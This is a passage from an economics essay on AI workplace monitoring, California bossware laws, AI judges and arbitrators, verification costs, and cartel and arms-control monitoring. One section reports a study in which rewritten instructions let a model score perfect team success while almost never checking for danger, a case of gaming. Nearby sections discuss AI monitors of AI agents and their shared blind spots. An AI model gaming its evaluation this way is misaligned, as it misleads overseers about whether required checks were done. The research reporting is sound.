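| Evaluate workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Do any of these | 90% | 79% | 40% |

The definition is broad enough to include programs that assign shifts or record working hours, whether or not they use AI. The OECD says this breadth is why the totals are so high.

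The item on the list closest to an AI monitor is software that tracks the content or tone of workers' conversations, calls or emails. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports, from the same survey, that 55 percent of US companies monitor the content of communications. The figure could include companies that use only simple filters to search emails for forbidden words. But the survey came before this year's price cuts, so the use of AI has probably grown since.

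Workers report less monitoring than managers do. Cullen and colleagues also cite a 2024 survey by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, in which 68 percent of American workers said their employer monitored them electronically. The most common methods were cameras (45 percent) and tracking of company computers and phones (37 percent). Much of the gap may be because managers were answering for a whole company, while workers were answering only for themselves. Some workers also won't know what their employer has installed.

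In Europe, many more companies have software that monitors workers than software that evaluates them. Companies with only monitoring software depend on managers to act on the records, and as with the hospital badges, the effect of monitoring can fade when managers don't. Software that rewards good work is also more common than software that punishes bad work (23 versus 14 percent across the six countries).

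Companies without any of these tools most often gave cost as the reason, so cheaper AI should lead some of them to adopt the tools. But in Europe and Japan the second most common reason was resistance from staff, which a lower price won't remove.

Sixty percent of managers who use the software think it has improved their decisions. Nearly two-thirds have at least one worry about it, most often that nobody is clearly accountable when it gets something wrong. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, calls the adoption rates alarming and the protections inadequate.

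### What the products can do and what employers do with them

Burger King announced this year that it was giving its staff Patty, an AI assistant in their headsets. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Patty tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", and alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low. The soda alerts help staff do their work, much as the location systems helped truck dispatchers. But a restaurant that buys the headset for these alerts also gets the courtesy records at little extra cost.

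A cashier can say "thank you" without being friendly, so the count measures only part of what customers want. The announcement is evidence of Burger King's plans, but it can't show whether service improved or how managers treat cashiers with low counts.

The same caution applies to lists of products. *Bossware Comes to California*, which the People's Technology Coalition published with the UC Berkeley Labor Center and other partners in October 2026, surveys monitoring and management software in the state. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, reports that the survey names dozens of platforms. Some of the tools it describes collect data on eye movements, gait or voice, and some keep tracking people outside working hours. The coalition consists of union federations and their allies, who want stricter laws. Its list shows what an employer could buy, but many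 employers may never switch on the most intrusive features.

Independent tests of the software provide evidence that doesn't come from vendors or campaigners. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data* describes how researchers from four universities examined what data nine widely used platforms collect and whether it reaches data brokers. If a poor score can follow a worker to the next employer, the worker risks losing more than the current job. That strengthens the incentive to comply, but it also makes a false alarm much more harmful to an honest worker.

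### Longer hours in jobs that are easy to monitor

If better monitoring lets employers tie pay and promotion more closely to effort, people should work harder, and longer hours would be one sign of that. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, looked for longer hours in the American Time Use Survey, which records how people spend a whole day in 15-minute steps. Their main data cover 124,385 people outside the tech industry, from 2004 to 2023.

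The survey has no question about whether employers use AI, so Jiang and colleagues used a GPT model to compare each occupation's official task list with the most-cited AI patents, then ranked occupations by how closely the two matched. Management analysts ranked near the top and barbers near the bottom. People in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the ranking worked 2.25 more hours a week than people in one a quarter of the way up. The gap shrank to about 1.15 hours when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between occupations.

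To study monitoring in particular, they used the pandemic, when many employers bought surveillance software for staff who had started working from home. They took 65 occupations that people could do remotely and had the GPT model rate how much AI surveillance would help an employer direct, evaluate and discipline workers in each. After 2020, the average workweek grew by 2.2 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of this ranking than in one at the 25th. Self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such increase, as the theory predicts.

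An extra 2.2 hours matters most to people on a fixed salary. Someone who goes from 40 hours to 42.2 without a raise earns 5 percent less per hour. This is another way workers can lose part of their rent when monitoring improves.

The study's weakness is that it doesn't observe actual monitoring, but relies on a language model's judgment of what surveillance could do in each occupation. The jobs easiest to monitor remotely may also be the ones where demand grew most after 2020, or where people spent their old commuting time working. The comparison with the self-employed helps here, but they make up only about a tenth of the respondents, so it could easily miss a modest effect. The survey also samples different people each year, so it can't track changes in the same person's work before and after monitoring software was introduced.

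Longer hours may not mean more effort either. If the software records time at the keyboard, the easiest way for workers to raise their recorded hours is to stay logged in. This would fit another result, that surveillance used to direct and evaluate workers was associated with longer hours, while surveillance used to discipline them had no statistically significant effect.

Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between AI exposure and employment, which is evidence against one rival explanation, that people worked longer because their employers had laid off coworkers. They also found that workers in more exposed occupations complained about surveillance more often in reviews on the website Glassdoor, although such complaints were rare everywhere.

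Workers who could easily leave their jobs seem to have kept more of the benefit of AI. Jiang and colleagues found that AI that helps people do their jobs went with longer hours and higher wages on average. In places where an occupation had many vacancies for each existing job, the increase in hours was 2.9 hours a week smaller. Where many employers competed for the same workers, it was 0.75 hours smaller, though this result is weaker. They conclude that workers with good alternatives can take some of the gain as free time. That is plausible, but they didn't run this test on the surveillance ratings, so the result doesn't show whether these workers also avoid being monitored.

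I find their largest estimate the hardest to believe. They find that in the year after ChatGPT's release, weekly working hours rose by 3.75 more in occupations with high exposure to generative AI than in those with low exposure, a difference of over a tenth of the average working week. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models*, linked survey answers from 25,000 people in Denmark to official records of their work, and could rule out that chatbots changed hours by more than 1 percent. Danish workplaces are different, and the study looked at chatbots rather than monitoring. Still, I would expect an effect as large as the American one to show up to some degree in the Danish data.

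### Workers who stop writing things down

A company can use a recording of a support call to check that the agent explained a fee, and also to train an AI to do the agent's job. Cullen and colleagues tested whether knowing this changes what workers are willing to share. In early 2025, they showed 1,039 full-time American workers one of two short videos about what AI can do at work. One of the videos also explained that companies can train AI on recordings of employees.

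Workers who saw the version about training were more often unwilling to share what they knew. Refusals rose by 35 percent on an index that combined five kinds of sharing. The clearest single effect was on willingness to write detailed documentation of their work. The difference in willingness to give a recorded demonstration could easily be due to chance, as could the signs that they would work more slowly or less well under monitoring.

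The workers risked nothing by giving these answers, and people tend to overstate their resistance when nothing is at stake, as Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found. In a later version of the study, reported in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 971 people could earn a $10 bonus by letting the researchers use their past survey answers to train AI. Of those who had seen the video about training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. Giving up $10 is still much easier than defying an employer, and most American companies that collect data on their workers don't let them opt out.

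About 70 percent of the workers who saw the training video liked the idea of owning their own work data and selling it to their employer. Cullen and colleagues use a model to show that this arrangement could leave them all worse off.

Suppose three equally skilled workers each produce $100 a day, and each bargains for half of what the company gains by employing them. Without AI, each earns $50. Now suppose the company can train an AI on a day's records from any one of them, and the AI can fill an empty position and produce $80 a day. Each worker then adds only $20 more than the AI would, and earns $10.

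Owning the data doesn't help a worker who bargains alone. If she refuses to sell, the company can train the AI just as well on the other two workers' records. The same is true for each of the three, so none of them can get anything for the data. If they bargain together, they can still demand half of everything, because the company would have no records and no workers if they refused.

| Who controls the records | Daily wage if the AI produces $80 | Daily wage if the AI produces $120 |
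|---|---|---|
| Nobody may train AI on them | $50 | $50 |
| The company | $10 | $0 |
| Each worker separately | $10 | $0 |
| The workers together | $50 | $60 |

This is the extreme case, in which any worker's records can replace any other's. A worker who knows something the others don't could charge for it. The model also has only one company, so nobody can respond to a low offer by taking a job elsewhere. And it ignores disagreements within the group. For example, a star salesperson might not want to split the money equally with a beginner.

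When the company owns the records, workers have a reason to hide what they know, just as the Chinese factory workers hid their faster methods. In the model, both sides lose if hiding is easy enough, because the company gets less work now and a worse AI later. A company could then gain by promising not to train AI on the records. But workers can't easily see what their employer does with a recording, so this promise needs monitoring too. Hollywood actors won such a promise in 2023, when their union's contract barred studios from training AI avatars on film recordings without consent.

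### Firing by software

California's governor signed two acts on September 30, 2026, that limit how employers can use monitoring. Starting July 1, 2027, the first bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If an employer relies mainly on the system, a person has to corroborate its output with the underlying data or other evidence, such as the employee's work. If the output can't be corroborated, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer also has to notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the data about the employee that the system used.

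An employer therefore can't enforce a rule that automatically dismisses anyone whose AI score falls below 70. It can still have the software flag a call, have a manager listen to it, and fire the employee on that basis. The rules on human review apply only to discipline and dismissal, so an AI score can apparently still determine a bonus. But the act bars employers from using these systems for any purpose that violates labor or civil-rights law, to infer a protected status such as religion, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and take action against those workers.

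The cost of the review matters most for small penalties. If a manager whose time costs $45 an hour spends 20 minutes checking a flagged call, the check costs $15. That is very little compared with the cost of replacing an employee, but a lot to spend on a written warning about one missed greeting. The act may do more to discourage frequent small punishments than to prevent firings.

Employers face a penalty of $500 per violation. By the deterrence formula, an employer that saves $15 by skipping a review needs to face at least a 3 percent chance of paying that penalty. Courts can also award punitive damages in cases that the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor brings. Once the Commissioner or prosecutor shows that an employer used such a system to discipline someone, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't mainly rely on the system.

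A union can agree to waive the act if its contract gives workers other protection from algorithmic management. The act protects employees, so it seems not to cover independent contractors. The bill that the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026) considered in April also covered "deactivation", which usually means removing a driver or courier from an app. If the act does not cover contractors, a company that wants to automate dismissals has one more reason to outsource the work. NELP's *When Bossware Manages Workers* (2025), a policy agenda from a group that campaigns for workers' rights, already lists outsourcing and the misclassification of employees as contractors among the harms of this software.

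Employers had won other changes before the bill passed. In 2025 the governor vetoed a version that would have made them warn workers before using such systems, a requirement he called overly burdensome. The new bill required notice only afterwards, according to *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. Senator Jerry McNerney's office argued in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that human oversight was needed to prevent abuses, and said the law would be the first of its kind in the country.

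### Reading emotions

California's second act bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) sets no start date, so the act should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws. The maximum penalty is again $500 per violation.

Patty can go on counting how often a cashier says "thank you", but the ban stops employers from using AI to judge whether the cashier sounds happy to say it. A supervisor who overhears the cashier can still judge that. Employers can therefore keep asking for a cheerful manner, but they have to pay a person to check it, as they did before AI.

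The California Labor Federation sponsored the bill. A California Assembly committee's analysis describes the tools it targets as particularly invasive and scientifically questionable, and mentions software that judges attention from webcam images of workers' faces and movements. If AI can't read emotions reliably, the ban also protects honest workers from false alarms. For example, a worker with a naturally flat voice could repeatedly fail a cheerfulness test while doing the job well.

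The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* shows that the association opposed the bill as part of a coalition and that the bill's author removed workers' right to bring their own lawsuits. Earlier drafts had also covered inferences drawn from the way people walk and inferences about protected activities. One practical objection is that employers may break the law without meaning to. KQED's *California's New AI 'Bossware' Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026) reports that it isn't clear how many realize that software they already use may violate the new rules.

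Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, a condition that California's act doesn't have. Software that detects anger in the wording of an email is therefore probably outside the European ban. The European fines are far larger, at up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

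| What an employer might want to do | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Let software fire anyone with a low score | Banned from July 2027 unless a person corroborates the score | Restricted by data-protection law |
| Pay a bonus if AI judges that a worker sounds cheerful | Banned from January 2027 | Banned |
| Have AI look for anger in workers' emails | Banned from January 2027 | Probably outside the emotion ban |
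| Pay a bonus if AI finds that a worker explained the fee | Allowed by both acts | Outside the emotion ban |
| Have a supervisor judge a worker's tone in person | Allowed by both acts | Outside the emotion ban |

Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised in its Plan to Make Work Pay to require employers to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. Such a rule would let workers bargain over all the terms of a contract together, though it wouldn't itself remove any of them. Workers could ask for a limit on using their records to train AI, which neither of the two California acts provides.

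## Tests of AI as a monitor and as a judge of breach

California will soon require employers to have a person corroborate an AI system's output before firing someone mainly because of it. How useful that check is depends on how often the AI is wrong. Proving a breach means finding out what happened, working out what the contract requires and deciding whether the conduct fell short. Researchers have mostly tested AI on the legal parts, using written cases in which the facts are already settled. There is much less evidence on how well AI can establish what someone did.

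### AI against federal judges

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger was badly injured in a car accident while her friend was driving. The court had already set her damages for harms such as pain and suffering at $750,000, and the only question left was which state's law applied. Nebraska law would let her collect the full amount, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

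Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a clear rule required them to apply the law of the state where the crash happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard required them to apply the law of the state most closely connected with the case, which here was the state where both friends lived. The researchers also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

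The judges reached the legally correct answer 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were right every time. Only older models that don't reason step by step did worse than the judges, and not by much. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favored the more sympathetic person. Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), used a war crimes case. In that study, sympathy for the defendant did influence the judges, while an older GPT model mostly followed precedent.

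Some of the judges' "errors" may have been deliberate. Posner and Saran point out that a loose standard gives judges discretion, which these judges may have used to reach a result they thought was fair. People who sign a contract requiring "reasonable care" may want whoever decides their dispute to have that discretion.

The case also came with full findings about the accident, so GPT-5 never had to decide who was telling the truth. An AI with this ability could tell a landlord and a tenant what their lease requires once they agree on what happened. When they disagree about what happened, as they often do, they need reliable evidence more than legal reasoning.

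### Different answers to the same question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in 500 hard disputes based on real cases. Even on the settings that make answers most predictable, the models sometimes switched sides when asked exactly the same question again. According to Posner and Saran, some models did this on up to half of the questions. All three models are now out of date. GPT-5's perfect score suggests that newer models are steadier when the law gives a clear answer, but it is little evidence of how they handle disputes that divide good lawyers.

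Answers can also change with the wording of the question. In one American case, an insurer's duty to pay depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and a judge asked a chatbot what the word ordinarily means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that the question assumes the word has one correct meaning. If ordinary readers were evenly split, a confident "yes" would hide their disagreement.

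*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested models on 138 questions of this kind, based on real insurance contracts and each worded in nine ways, and compared the models' answers with people's. It concludes that training on huge amounts of text isn't enough to prepare a model for this work. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models are less sensitive to wording than small ones and agree with people to some extent, but still give some implausible answers.

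This matters in a dispute because each side will choose the wording that helps it. An insurer could try nine versions of a question and show the court only the most favorable answer. The parties could prevent this by naming the model and the exact question in the contract, before either knows what the dispute will be about.

They could also let the model leave a question open. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on checking 50 commercial contracts against company policies, lets the systems list ambiguous clauses separately for review, so a person has to read only those clauses.

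A company that keeps its recordings private by running AI on its own computers may have to accept more mistakes. *ContractEval* (2025) compared 19 models on finding 41 kinds of risky clause in commercial contracts. Open-source models, which a company can run itself, were less often correct than proprietary ones, although the gap may have changed since then.

### How many mistakes are too many?

Under the deterrence condition, a client who checks every event needs a stake of at least g/(d − f), where g is the gain from cheating, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Posner and Saran report overall accuracy, not separate rates for missed breaches and false alarms. If the judges err at the same rate whether or not there was a breach, their 52 percent accuracy means a detection rate of 52 percent and a false alarm rate of 48 percent. The table applies these rates to the caterer who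 could gain $50 by serving frozen fish.

| Accuracy of whoever decides | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Stake needed | Average wrongful penalty per honest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judges' score | 52% | 48% | $1,250 | $600 |
| 3% errors | 97% | 3% | $53 | $1.60 |
| 0.8% errors | 99.2% | 0.8% | $51 | $0.41 |
| GPT-5's score | 100% | 0% | $50 | $0 |

Nearly random decisions deter almost nobody from cheating, because honest caterers lose their stake nearly as often as dishonest ones. If a model judged breaches as accurately as GPT-5 did on the legal reasoning test, the $50 stake would be enough, but that test doesn't measure how well a model would recognize frozen fish.

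When a check costs as little as $0.40, its errors limit the contract more than its price does. A model that makes no mistakes in 100 cases could still have a true error rate as high as 3 percent. At that rate, false alarms cost an honest caterer an average of $1.60 per event, four times the price of the check. The two costs are equal when the error rate is about 0.8 percent. To be reasonably sure that false alarms are that rare, the client would need to see about 375 honest events in a row without one.

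If the errors are random, the client can ask the model three times and go with the majority answer. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would then be right 97 percent of the time. The average wrongful penalty would fall from $6.25 to about $1.50, and checking would cost an extra 80 cents. But this doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, for example by treating all fish in white boxes as frozen.

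### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

A client and a caterer could agree to accept whatever an AI decides, but if the loser then refuses to pay, the winner has to go to court. Courts will usually enforce a decision reached through arbitration, a private hearing that both sides agree to. The American Arbitration Association, which runs such hearings, launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

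The association's guide, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, describes a system limited to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can settle from documents. Both parties have to agree to use it, and they first confirm that the AI has summarized their claims correctly. The AI then drafts a decision with references to the evidence. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, corrects it where necessary and issues the final award. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

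The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that limiting the system to documents excludes cases that depend on witnesses' testimony or credibility. A builder and a homeowner who remember a conversation differently can't use it. If they had recorded the conversation, the transcript would be a document, so AI monitoring could create the records that AI arbitration needs.

The association says that early testing showed savings of at least 35 percent and decisions 20 to 25 percent faster. If that is right, smaller claims would become worth bringing. A subcontractor owed $8,000 won't spend $10,000 on arbitration, but might spend $6,500.

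*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had not produced an award by March 2026. Once a dispute has started, the side that owes money has little reason to agree to a faster decision. Companies might be more willing to agree when they sign the contract, before they know which side they will be on.

It is also unclear how much work the human has to do. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI, and raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone could tell. An arbitrator who approves every draft adds cost without catching errors, but having the arbitrator redo all the work removes most of the savings.

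### Writing for the AI that reads the record

Nobody in these tests stood to gain from fooling the AI. Once pay depends on an AI's reading of a record, people will learn which records get them paid, and they can produce accurate ones that don't show what the customer wanted to know. For example, a salesperson can rush through the cancellation fee so that the customer can't follow it, even though the transcript looks clear. A builder can photograph only the neatest corner of the room.

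AI also makes it cheaper to forge records. Forging convincing delivery notes might once have taken the caterer three hours. At $20 an hour, that is $60 of her time, more than the $50 she would gain from serving frozen fish. With AI the forgery might cost $1, so cheating becomes profitable unless the monitor can spot the fakes. The client can reduce this risk by getting the record from someone with less reason to lie, for example by asking the fish supplier to send its invoices directly to the client.

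Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect buyers to pay more for work whose origin they can verify through digital signatures and logs that reveal tampering. Like the baked clay envelopes of ancient shipping, a digital signature proves that nobody has changed the contents since they were sealed. It doesn't prove that the contents were right to begin with, so a caterer could still sign a real video of last week's fish and present it as today's.

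### Billing for a strong model and running a weak one

The company that supplies an AI monitor can cheat too, by billing for an expensive model, secretly running a cheap one and keeping the difference. At OpenAI's prices, reading 1,000 hours of transcripts costs about $150 with its most expensive GPT-6 model and $1.50 with its cheapest. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that this kind of substitution is hard to detect from the answers alone. Customers can plant test cases with known answers when the monitor's job is to report whether a breach occurred, but this is harder when its job is to write something.

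Saig and colleagues' solution is to pay for quality and inspect in two stages. The customer first checks a cheap sign of quality, then pays for a proper inspection only when that sign makes it worthwhile. The researchers tested this on published results for three OpenAI models answering 805 requests. The cheap sign was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and in the inspection a person compared the answer with one from a reference model. They assumed that an answer that won this comparison was worth $2 to the customer.

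In the best contract, the customer pays 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it. She has every short answer inspected and pays 47 cents if it wins the comparison and nothing if it loses. Length matters because the cheapest of the three models tended to write longer answers than the most expensive one, so a short answer that wins is a good sign that the provider ran the expensive model. The customer gains an average of $1.00 per answer, 14 percent more than with the best contract that doesn't adapt its inspections.

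Saig and colleagues also studied AI agents that fix software bugs, where the customer can run a few tests first and more later. When tests are cheap, it is best to run the extra ones if the code passes all of the first ones. When tests cost more, it is better to run the extra ones only if the code fails all of the first ones, presumably because a strong model rarely fails them all. When tests are expensive enough, it is best to skip the extra ones.

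Saig and colleagues also show that if an inspection can only reduce the payment, random inspection no longer leads to ever rarer checks with ever larger prizes. For example, the customer could agree to pay the full price unless a random inspection finds a fault.

These are calculations from old test results, and no real provider has had to respond to such a contract. In the model, a provider can cheat only by running a different AI. A real provider could also tell the cheap AI to write answers of whatever length paid best, which would make length a worse sign of quality.

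### Do incentives work on AI agents?

Saig and colleagues' contracts give the provider a reason to do good work. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives would work on the agents themselves. Bonuses and fines influence people who want money, and an AI agent may not want any. Developers could train it to want money, but its interests would then conflict with its user's. Many failures also come from incompetence, which fines don't fix. And people will struggle to monitor agents that work much faster than humans and make decisions that are hard to interpret.

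*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) uses a game to test whether AI agents respond to incentives. Each agent can earn a reward from its own task, or give up that reward and spend points to uncover a danger that threatens its partner. In one version, with the numbers scaled up, the agent's own task is worth 35 points and the check might use up 10. Checking secures a team reward of 100 points, so the team benefits, but the agent benefits only if its share of that reward is more than 45 points.

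OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely. It never checked when checking would have lost it 5 points, and always did when it would have gained 5 points. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost identically. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46 percent of the decisions where checking was against its own interest, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 98 percent. Both Claude models could work out which choice would earn more points. Their written explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and put protecting the partner first.

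Economic models of incentives therefore predict the behavior of some AI agents very well, while other agents do more than their incentives require, as many of the call-center workers did. But an AI model may not be equally helpful in every setting. In a fuller version of the game, where the partner was also an AI and the agents had to pass on warnings, Fable checked 56 percent of the time when checking was free and 6 percent of the time when it cost 15 points.

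Malenfant also found a clear case of gaming when an automated method rewrote the instructions of the model Muse Spark to improve its score. Team success rose from 22 to 100 percent, while checking fell from 51 percent to almost zero. In the original game, the option that looked best was always the dangerous one, so the new instructions let the model avoid danger without checking for it. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 percent in one version and to zero in another.

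A customer who saw only the perfect results would have thought the agents were checking carefully. To avoid this mistake, the customer could pay partly for evidence of the checks, or test the agents on cases where the usual pattern doesn't hold.

### Can AI check the work of AI?

AI agents are easier to monitor than people in one respect. Kolt notes that developers can design agents to record everything they do, and can read the reasoning steps an agent writes down, although these may not reflect how it reached a decision. There are soon more records than people can read. Kolt calls using more AI to monitor the agents "promising—though potentially perilous", because the monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents and people may come to rely on them.

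In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) write that an AI agent can monitor the agents it supervises if their work is easy to check and they have no reason to hide anything. The paper argues that system designers can't count on either condition.

Catalini and colleagues make a broader argument that AI cuts the cost of doing work faster than the cost of verifying it. The cost of doing the work falls as computing power and data grow. They write the cost of verifying it as

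w × t/S.

Here w is an expert's wage, t is how long the result takes to become clear, and S is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors almost immediately, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. If AI cuts the cost of writing a report from $500 to $5 and an expert still charges $100 to check it, checking rises from about 17 percent of the total cost to about 95 percent.

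Catalini and colleagues expect many companies to skip the check, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. They also warn of a future shortage of experts, because if AI does the routine work that beginners learn from, fewer people will gain the experience needed to do the checking.

One reply is that AI can also do the checking. If an AI check costs $1 and an expert check costs $100, having the expert read only the one report in ten that the AI flags cuts the average cost from $100 to $11 per report. Catalini and colleagues accept that some work, such as a mathematical proof, is easy to verify. But in their theory, once a machine can measure whether a check has succeeded, the check counts as ordinary work rather than human verification, so the verification that remains is expensive partly by definition. They don't measure how much of the economy's checking is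 of this kind.

A more serious problem for AI checking is that the checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the report, if the two had similar training. Suppose 4 percent of AI-written reports contain a serious error, and the customer expects the checker to catch nine errors in ten. The customer then expects 0.4 percent of the reports to still contain one. If shared blind spots mean the checker catches only four in ten, the figure is 2.4 percent, six times as high. A checker from a different developer might do better, but to find out, the customer has to pay people to examine a random sample of the reports that the AI approved.

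AI also can't make slow results arrive sooner. A homeowner can have an AI inspect photographs of a new roof for known mistakes, but she has to wait 20 years to learn whether the roof lasts that long. Until then she depends on a guarantee from someone who can afford to honor it. Catalini and colleagues expect companies that sell AI work to compete on such guarantees, which would favor companies with enough money to cover large losses.

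## Case histories of agreements between rivals: cartels, arms control and trade secrets

If two governments agree to limit their weapons, no court can force either of them to comply. Companies that fix prices together can't sue the one that undercuts the rest. An inventor could sue an investor who steals an idea, but would struggle to prove the theft. The injured party often has to punish the violation itself, by cutting its own prices or building its own weapons.

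### Why the speed of detection matters

Suppose two concrete suppliers keep their prices high, and each earns $40,000 a month more than it would if they competed. One of them could offer secret discounts and take business from the other. This earns the cheater an extra g dollars a month until the other supplier notices, T months later, and cuts its own prices for good. The cheater then loses the $40,000 a month. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, cheating doesn't pay as long as

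g(1 − δ^T) ≤ 40,000 × δ^T.

The table sets δ at 0.98, which allows for interest and for the chance that the arrangement ends for some other reason.

| Time before the other supplier notices | Largest monthly gain from cheating that the agreement can survive |
|---|---|
| One month | $1,960,000 |
| Three months | $640,000 |
| One year | $146,000 |
| Two years | $64,000 |

Faster detection therefore lets rivals keep agreements that would otherwise be too tempting to break. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise argues that even impatient governments can cooperate if each can notice a breach and respond quickly.

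### Danish concrete

In the early 1990s, Danish concrete suppliers published list prices but gave many customers large confidential discounts. The Danish Competition Council thought this secrecy weakened competition, so in October 1993 it decided to collect invoices from 18 plants and publish the actual prices each charged for two standard grades, about once a quarter. It hoped builders would use the figures to find cheaper suppliers. But the average price of those grades rose 19 percent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose about 2 percent.

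*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) argues that the Council helped the suppliers monitor each other. George Stigler pointed out in 1964 that firms trying to keep prices high need to see what their rivals actually charge, because secret discounts would otherwise bring prices down.

The effect was clearest around Aarhus, where the plants in the Council's sample supplied almost the whole market. The Council released its first figures on April 8, 1994. Between April and July, prices at the four plants competing there rose by 20 to 25 percent. Their prices had differed from the average by up to 30 percent but ended up within about 4 percent of it, and the largest discounts disappeared. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the Council covered only half of the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were mostly too far apart to compete.

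A recovery in construction doesn't explain the price increase. Danish concrete production grew by almost 20 percent in 1994, but the suppliers had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987 they produced over 50 percent more than in 1994 and still used only about 41 percent of their production capacity and 62 percent of their delivery capacity. Higher costs don't explain the increase either, because wages and energy prices barely changed and cement became cheaper. In a general boom, the average price of all Danish concrete should also have risen along with the two grades whose prices were published, but it didn't.

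The study has no prices from before January 1994, because the Council refused to share them, and none from regions where the Council published nothing. Prices might have been unusually low at the start, since construction had only recently come out of a deep recession. Publication is still the best explanation for such a sudden rise and for the way the plants' prices converged. The Council stopped publishing the figures in 1996.

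The suppliers' trade association could not easily have done the same job, because a supplier that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them, and Albaek and colleagues note that checking its reports would have been expensive. An AI monitor that read every member's invoices could remove most of that expense. Suppliers can check each other's prices with the same technology that lets a client check a caterer's fish, but the builders who pay those prices have no say in the agreement.

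### Software that recommends rents

The US government is trying to limit this kind of monitoring in the rental market. In August 2024 it sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes a proposed settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' sensitive information to set rents.

Under its settlement, RealPage could still train its models on private data that is at least 12 months old, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. Data that old is much less useful for catching a landlord who undercuts the others. In the concrete example, slowing detection from one month to a year cuts by more than 90 percent the temptation to undercut that the agreement can survive. But if competing landlords follow the same software's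 recommendations, their rents could move together without any of them monitoring the others. The settlement therefore also requires RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing, as The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) reports, so it doesn't establish that landlords colluded. Other parts of the case have continued, and in June 2026 a federal judge approved a $7 million settlement between nine states and the landlord LivCor, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The states had accused LivCor of using the software to align its rents with competitors' rents.

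### Inspections that reveal too much

Rival governments could save a great deal of money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but they rarely do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse to let inspectors go anywhere because the inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy in a war. They point out that such access could remove each side's fear that the other will cheat, which is the usual explanation for why these agreements are rare.

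Suppose a government would gain 30 points from building a banned weapon undetected and lose 20 if inspectors caught it. If inspectors catch a share p of violations, the government expects no net gain from cheating when 20p is at least 30(1 − p), so p has to be at least 60 percent.

The inspecting government may also be tempted to attack. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 points to it, while attacking is worth 15p, because more thorough inspections reveal more weaknesses. It will keep the agreement only if p is no more than 67 percent. Inspections that catch between 60 and 67 percent of violations therefore give both sides reason to keep the agreement. If the weapons are next to more sensitive secrets, an attack might be worth 25p. The upper limit then falls to 40 percent, which is below the 60 percent minimum, so no level of inspection works.

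Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two sides could always reach an agreement by making inspections thorough enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

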